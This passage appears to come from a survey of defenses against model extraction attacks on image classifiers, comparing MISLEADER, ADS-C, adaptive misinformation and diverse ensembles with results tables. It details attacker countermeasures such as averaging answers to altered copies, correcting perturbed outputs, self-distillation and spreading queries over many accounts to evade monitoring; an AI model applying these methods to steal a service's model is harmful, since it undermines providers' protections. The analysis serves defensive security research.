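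Accuracy for honest users rose slightly, from 94.91% to 95.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.71% to 78.15% on CIFAR-100, probably because averaging several networks tends to remove some of their individual errors. But these figures come from ordinary test pictures. A customer who sends a gray or badly cropped photograph may get worse answers, because such photographs closely resemble the altered pictures the defender used to train the networks to be hard to imitate.

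### Did MISLEADER face an attacker with in-distribution data?

MISLEADER still appears to work when the attacker has similar data. DFME and DFMS both use generated pictures, but the appendix adds a Knockoff Nets attack using pictures that Cheng and colleagues say came from a distribution "similar" to the training data. They do not name the dataset. Against this attack, MISLEADER lowered clone accuracy from 85.39% to 54.85% on CIFAR-10, from 53.04% to 28.76% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.18% to 40.35% on MNIST.

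For that comparison, Cheng and colleagues may have used the same pictures as Kariyappa and colleagues did in 2021. The three accuracies without a defense are identical to those in the 2021 paper, as are the three for that paper's ensemble of diverse models. In the 2021 experiments, the thief sent only OOD pictures, such as CIFAR-100 photographs to the CIFAR-10 classifier. If Cheng and colleagues used the same pictures, their thief had no ID data. If they used different ones, the accuracies with and without their defense are not comparable.

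Their theorems don't settle the matter either. One covers an attacker whose queries follow the training distribution, but it bounds only how far the defense's training objective on a finite sample can differ from its value on the whole distribution, not how accurate the clone will be. The other, on data-free attacks, gives an upper limit on how much worse a clone imitates the target on real pictures than on generated ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that their defense pushes the generated pictures further from the real ones, which raises this limit. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee that the clone will be worse.

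Another reason to doubt that MISLEADER would stop a thief with ID data is that it classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, so a thief who sends similar pictures and keeps only the top class gets about 95% correct labels. Shafran and colleagues argue more generally that no defense can truly stop a thief who samples only from the honest distribution, unless it also damages the service for honest users.

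### ADS-C

In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (July 2026) assume that the attacker has unlabeled pictures from the same distribution as the training data. They call the assumptions behind OOD detection "futile" against such an attacker, citing Cheng and colleagues, but do not test a detector themselves. They add that attackers can evade monitoring by opening many accounts.

Their defense, ADS-C, never changes the top class but distorts the probabilities to make them a bad lesson for a clone. The defender trains a small network as a stand-in for the thief's clone and makes two copies of it. He adjusts one copy to be slightly worse at imitating the target and the other to be slightly better. For each class y, he then compares their probabilities:

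Δ(y) = [log p_worse(y) − log p_better(y)] / 2ε

A high Δ(y) means that a clone would get worse at the task if it learned to expect class y for this picture. The service adds λ · Δ(y) to the logarithm of each class's probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The size of this adjustment is ε.

Without a limit, this often changes the top class too. At λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, it cost the service 12.2 points of accuracy and the clone only 5.9. ADS-C therefore reduces the strength separately for each query:

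λ(x) = the smallest value of (gap_j − m) / c_j, but no less than 0 and no more than λ

The minimum runs over the classes j that the distortion would bring closer to the top class. The gap is the top class's lead over class j in raw score, c_j is how fast the distortion closes that lead, and m, set to 0.05, is a small lead that must remain.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, husky and beagle, and husky leads by 2, which gives it a probability of 88%. If c_j is 4, the top class would change at a strength of 0.5. ADS-C stops at (2 − 0.05) / 4, or about 0.49. The customer still sees husky ranked first, but with a probability of 51%.

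Ullah and Khojasteh let the thief send the target's entire training set, without labels, and tested ADS-C at λ = 3:

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Clone, soft labels, no defense | Clone, soft labels, ADS-C | Clone, hard labels, with or without ADS-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.07% | 47.84% | 34.51% | – |

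The soft-label clones lost 13 to 30 points of accuracy, while the service's own accuracy stayed the same. But as Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge, the defense doesn't affect an attacker who ignores the probabilities. The hard-label clones were about as accurate as the undefended soft-label ones, because the targets were so confident that their probabilities contained little information beyond the top class. On CIFAR-10, the median probability of the top class was above 99.999%.

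Returning only class names would leave this attacker in the same position. It would also spare customers false probabilities, which Ullah and Khojasteh admit are a drawback for anyone who uses the probabilities, for example to calculate risk.

If an attacker has in-distribution data and keeps only the top class, the defense can hurt the clone only by returning wrong classes, and honest customers get these at about the same rate. Ullah and Khojasteh measured this with a version that lifts the limit for a random tenth of all images. On CIFAR-10, the hard-label clone's accuracy fell by 8.5 points, to 73.1%, and the service's fell by 7.9. On CIFAR-100, the clone lost 8.5 points and the service lost 6.4.

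## Can an attacker spot or cancel out the false answers?

An attacker who has no images like the training data may still know how the defense works, and can then throw away the false answers or try to repair them. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. Defenders have a reply to most of them but have tested few of these replies.

### Keeping only the confident answers

Adaptive misinformation returns the target's own answer only when the target's top probability is above the threshold τ. At τ = 0.90, a reply of "husky, 55%" is almost certainly false, and a thief who knows the threshold can discard it and lose nothing. Discarding replies below τ removes nearly all the false answers if the misinformation model's top probabilities are mostly low, but few of them if it often gives replies like "poodle, 97%".

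Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that this filter would not help the attacker much, because only a small share of his queries get true answers and he would have to send far more of them. They also point to the remedy described earlier, matching the two networks' confidence. They did not test either argument.

The argument about small shares depends on the detector. In tests by Atli and colleagues, a plain MSP detector let through about two thirds of the ImageNet photographs sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Outlier exposure would probably lower that share, but an attacker who can keep even half of the answers needs only twice as many queries to collect the same number.

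The defender could probably match the two networks' confidence, because making a false answer more confident doesn't change its top class. But that would leave other clues, such as which classes rank highest together. For a husky, a true answer might put malamute second, while a false one might put poodle first and an unrelated breed second. A thief could train a classifier to notice such patterns.

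A service that returns only hard labels removes all of these clues, since the thief sees no probabilities.

### Averaging the answers to altered copies

The ensemble of diverse models uses a secret hash to choose which of its five networks answers each picture. An attacker who got all five answers to the same picture could average them and train on the much smoother result. He can't choose the network, but he can send several altered copies of the picture and hope that the hash assigns them to different networks.

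Kariyappa and colleagues tested this on their own defense. Their thief sent five copies of each picture, with random changes to position, size, shape and color, and trained the clone on the average answer:

| Target's task | Clone, no defense | Clone, ensemble | Clone, ensemble with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.18% | 51.34% | 72.00% |
| FashionMNIST | 34.76% | 15.28% | 15.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39% | 68.50% | 63.89% |
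| CIFAR-100 | 53.04% | 41.16% | 50.98% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.85% | 30.15% | 54.78% |

They describe the defense as effective against this attack because the clones are still less accurate than clones of an undefended model. That description is generous, since averaging recovered 83% of the accuracy that the clone had lost to the defense on CIFAR-100, 62% on Flowers-17 and 53% on MNIST. On CIFAR-100 and Flowers-17, the clone did at least as well as a clone of five networks trained without the diversity loss, so averaging canceled the benefit of training with that loss.

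Kariyappa and colleagues give two reasons why averaging doesn't work better. The hash sends most altered copies to the same network, and large changes to a picture can change each network's answer. The second reason may explain the drop on CIFAR-10. In *QUEEN*'s CIFAR-10 tests, averaging over randomly distorted copies cut a clone's accuracy from 87.42% to 65.43% even when the service had no defense. But CIFAR-100 pictures are just as small, and the ensemble used the same secret task for its hash there, so it's unclear why averaging helped so much on CIFAR-100 and hurt on CIFAR-10.

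The averaging attack takes five times as many queries. For 50,000 pictures, the extra 200,000 queries would cost $200 to $400 at the prices quoted earlier. Averaging also lets an attacker use any remaining budget after running out of pictures. The attack on Flowers-17 used only 15,620 indoor scenes, and when Kariyappa and colleagues doubled the query budget without averaging, the clone's accuracy stayed at 30.15%.

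A service might notice the copies. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest using PRADA to detect them, and *D-ADD* suggests watching for an unusual number of queries with nearly identical features, but neither paper tests its suggestion against averaging. Honest customers also send near-copies, as in the PRADA tests with a simulated car. A thief with several accounts can also send each copy from a different one.

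If MisGUIDE draws a new random answer for every query, averaging should work even better against it, because the thief can send the same flagged picture repeatedly until the true class is clear. The defender can prevent this by making the random choice depend on the picture, as the ensemble does.

Averaging the answers to altered copies of a picture does little against adaptive misinformation. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three cropped or mirrored copies of each picture. The clone's accuracy rose from 82.84% to 84.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.45% to 64.05% on CIFAR-100, but fell by two to three points on two other tasks. One would expect this because the false answers come from one fixed network, so the copies of a flagged picture tend to get similar false answers, which averaging doesn't correct.

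The same experiments show that hard labels give limited protection. If a service labels two copies "husky" and one "malamute", the thief can average the labels to get a rough probability of 67% for husky. When the service returned true hard labels with no other defense, averaging raised clone accuracy on all four tasks, by 2.7 to 5.7 points.

### Learning to undo the changes

Other attacks try to recover the true answer from the altered one before training the clone. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calls this step a recovery mechanism. The attack in *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) first identifies the defense from the pattern of its answers, then corrects those answers with a trained network.

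To train the correcting network, the thief needs pairs of true and altered answers. The target doesn't provide these pairs, so he makes his own by training small classifiers on public data and applying the defense to their answers. He then trains the network to turn each altered answer back into the original. Tang and colleagues used 20 such classifiers and a million pairs in their version of the attack. They skipped the step of identifying the defense because their thief already knew it.

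They also designed a stronger attack, partial Bayes, which uses a table that pairs many possible true answers with the answer the defense would return for each. When the service replies "poodle, 95%", the attacker finds every row with that reply and averages the true answers in those rows. A third attack, D-DAE+, trains D-DAE's correcting network on the same table.

The table below shows clone accuracy with 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries. All columns after the second are for a service with adaptive misinformation:

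| Target's task | No defense | No correction | D-DAE | D-DAE+ | Partial Bayes | Top class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech-256) | 83.00% | 76.22% | 77.38% | 77.52% | 82.78% | 67.20% |
| Bird species | 71.28% | 52.09% | 39.09% | 53.43% | 71.61% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96% | 63.45% | 61.93% | 61.79% | 65.59% | 52.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.32% | 82.84% | 77.30% | 84.17% | 87.13% | 80.30% |

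D-DAE helped the attacker slightly on Caltech-256 and hurt him on the other three tasks. A likely reason is that the false answers come from a network he has never seen. If he trains his own misinformation model, it will make different mistakes, and a network that learns to correct those is unlikely to correct the defender's.

Partial Bayes, by contrast, seems to defeat adaptive misinformation completely. But Tang and colleagues built its table from the target's true answers to the 50,000 queries, which a real thief doesn't have. They filled the table with 20 random variations of each answer. They point out that the thief doesn't know which rows belong to which query, and that the variations are fairly loose. Even so, a thief who had a list of the true answers would have little need to correct the false ones.

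Using this table against adaptive misinformation raises a further problem. The method assumes the thief can compute each altered answer from the true answer alone, but adaptive misinformation's answers also depend on the picture and on the defender's secret second network. Tang and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this. If they paired the variations with the misinformation model's actual answer for the same picture, the thief could use that answer to look up the 20 variations of the right answer and average them.

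Their own theory also gives reason to doubt that a real thief could do so well. They prove a limit on any correction that uses only the answers:

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h(Y | Ŷ) / NC)

Y stands for the true answers, Ŷ for the answers the attacker receives, and Ỹ for the attacker's corrected versions. N is the number of queries and C is the number of classes. The conditional entropy h measures how uncertain the true answers remain once the attacker has seen the altered ones. Suppose a defense returns the same reply whether the true answer is 90% or 60% husky, and both are equally likely. The attacker's best guess is 75%, which is wrong in either case. Similarly, if a false answer about a cat reveals almost nothing about the target's true answer, the attacker can't recover the true answer by correcting the false one.

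The partial Bayes results are therefore best read as an upper limit on what correction could achieve. *QUEEN* found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where D-DAE lowered the clone's accuracy from 83.17% to 78.38%, while partial Bayes raised it to 86.93%.

*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes another attack that identifies a defense and then restores the answers it changed. According to its abstract, the attack improved clone accuracy by up to 82.42% against four defenses and also worked on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++. The abstract doesn't name the defenses, so it's unclear whether they include adaptive misinformation.

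The last column of the table suggests that a service could counter these attacks by combining adaptive misinformation with hard labels, which give the attacker no probabilities to correct. On the bird task, a thief who used only the top class got a clone with 27.27% accuracy, compared with 49.10% when the service returned true hard labels. On the other tasks, the clone's accuracy was about 3 to 5 points lower with the combination than with hard labels alone. Honest users lost between 0.8 and 1.5 points of accuracy, as well as the probabilities.

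### Training that tolerates wrong labels

An attacker can also leave the false answers in the training data and train the clone so that it doesn't memorize them. This works with hard labels too.

*Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021) uses self-distillation, which requires no extra queries. The attacker takes a picture he hasn't sent to the target, covers random parts of it in several ways, and averages the current clone's answers to these versions. He then trains a new clone on these averages together with the target's labels. The averages reflect what the clone has learned from all its pictures, so they reduce the effect of any single wrong label.

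Their full attack has a second part, which covers the area of a picture that the clone relies on most and asks the target to label the result. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only hard labels, with 30,000 queries based on ImageNet photographs:

| Threshold τ | Accuracy for honest users | Knockoff Nets clone | Full attack without self-distillation | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
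| No defense | 91.56% | 74.44% | 79.02% | 80.47% |
| 0.5 | 91.23% | 74.13% | 78.66% | 79.95% |
| 0.7 | 89.10% | 73.61% | 73.61% | 78.25% |
| 0.9 | 85.14% | 54.98% | 61.81% | 74.40% |

Self-distillation added 1.5 points with no defense and 12.6 points at the strictest threshold. At that threshold, adaptive misinformation lowered the thief's score by 6.1 points and honest users' by 6.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defense is almost ineffective against their attack.

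This is the clearest published result for a countermeasure that a real thief could use against adaptive misinformation, but it covers only one task. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so some of the thief's photographs showed things that the CIFAR-10 classifier recognizes. Wang and colleagues' description of the defense also omits outlier exposure, which suggests they tested a weaker detector. A thief whose pictures were all unlike the images the classifier was built for would get fewer true labels, and self-distillation can't supply information that the clone never received.

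The experiment also shows that selecting queries strategically can hurt the attacker. Some attacks pick the pictures the clone is least confident about, because training on their labels should improve it most. At τ = 0.7, the accuracy of a clone trained this way fell from 74.21% to 64.84%, while the Knockoff Nets clone, which used randomly chosen pictures, lost less than a percentage point. The target is probably also less confident about the pictures these attacks pick, so the detector flags more of them.

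### Checking the answers against a public image model

An attacker could compare each answer with the prediction of a free public image model and discard the answers that conflict. None of the studies above tested this against a defense that misleads OOD queries, so its benefit can only be estimated by calculation.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and 30% of its answers are true. Suppose also that the public model recognizes the right class 70% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine. The classifier and the public model will then agree on about 23% of the pictures, and 90% of those labels will be right. By keeping only those labels, the thief gets a smaller set that is much more accurate than either source alone.

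But this check works only for pictures that show one of the target's classes, which the detector is less likely to flag. If the attacker sends a picture of a cat to a dog-breed classifier, the useful answer is the one the target would have given without the defense, and a public model that recognizes the cat can't supply it. The check also becomes less useful as public models improve, because an attacker with a free model that labels the task well has less reason to query the target.

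### Buying more true answers

Kariyappa and Qureshi concede that a thief with unlimited queries could copy the whole system, including its defense. Sanyal and colleagues cite theoretical work that calls model extraction "inevitable" for any reasonably accurate model, even if the service returns hard labels and randomizes its answers. They also cite it for the claim that a thief can make OOD-based defenses ineffective by adapting his queries. Neither claim includes an estimate of the resources the attack would require.

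The cost depends on s, the share of queries that get true answers, and on whether the thief can recognize them. If he can, he needs N/s queries to collect N true answers. If he can't, and the false answers are random, the rule for random labels given earlier says that he needs about N/s². For N = 50,000, at one to two dollars per thousand queries:

| Share of true answers, s | Queries if he can pick out the true answers | Cost | Queries if he can't | Cost |
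|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100,000 | $100–200 | 200,000 | $200–400 |
| 10% | 500,000 | $500–1,000 | 5 million | $5,000–10,000 |
| 1% | 5 million | $5,000–10,000 | 500 million | $500,000–1 million |

A filter that recognizes true answers therefore cuts the cost by a factor of 1/s, which matters most when the detector is good. An imperfect filter falls in between. If it keeps a share a of the true answers and a share b of the false ones, the thief needs about

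N · [s·a + (1 − s)·b] / (s·a)²

queries. With s = 10%, a filter that keeps all the true answers and a fifth of the false ones brings the total to 1.4 million, instead of 5 million without a filter and 500,000 with a perfect one.

Some defenses, such as adaptive misinformation, give consistent false answers. More queries don't average these errors away, so the figures for a thief who can't recognize the false answers don't apply to such defenses.

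The attacker may also run out of images before using up the budget. ImageNet's 1.2 million images would yield 50,000 true answers only if s were at least 4%. An attacker with an image generator doesn't have this problem.

The true answers the thief gets may be more useful than average. *QUEEN* reports that a classifier learns more from pictures near the center of their class, as measured by the target's features, than from pictures at the edge. A detector that passes only queries classified with high confidence probably favors pictures near the center, so the thief loses mostly the less useful answers. He may also learn which kinds of picture get through and send more of them, which would raise s as the attack goes on.

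Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that sending so many queries would expose the attacker, because a service can blacklist a customer who sends a large share of OOD pictures. At s = 1%, the detector would flag 99 of every 100 of the attacker's queries, which the service would easily notice if they all came from one account.
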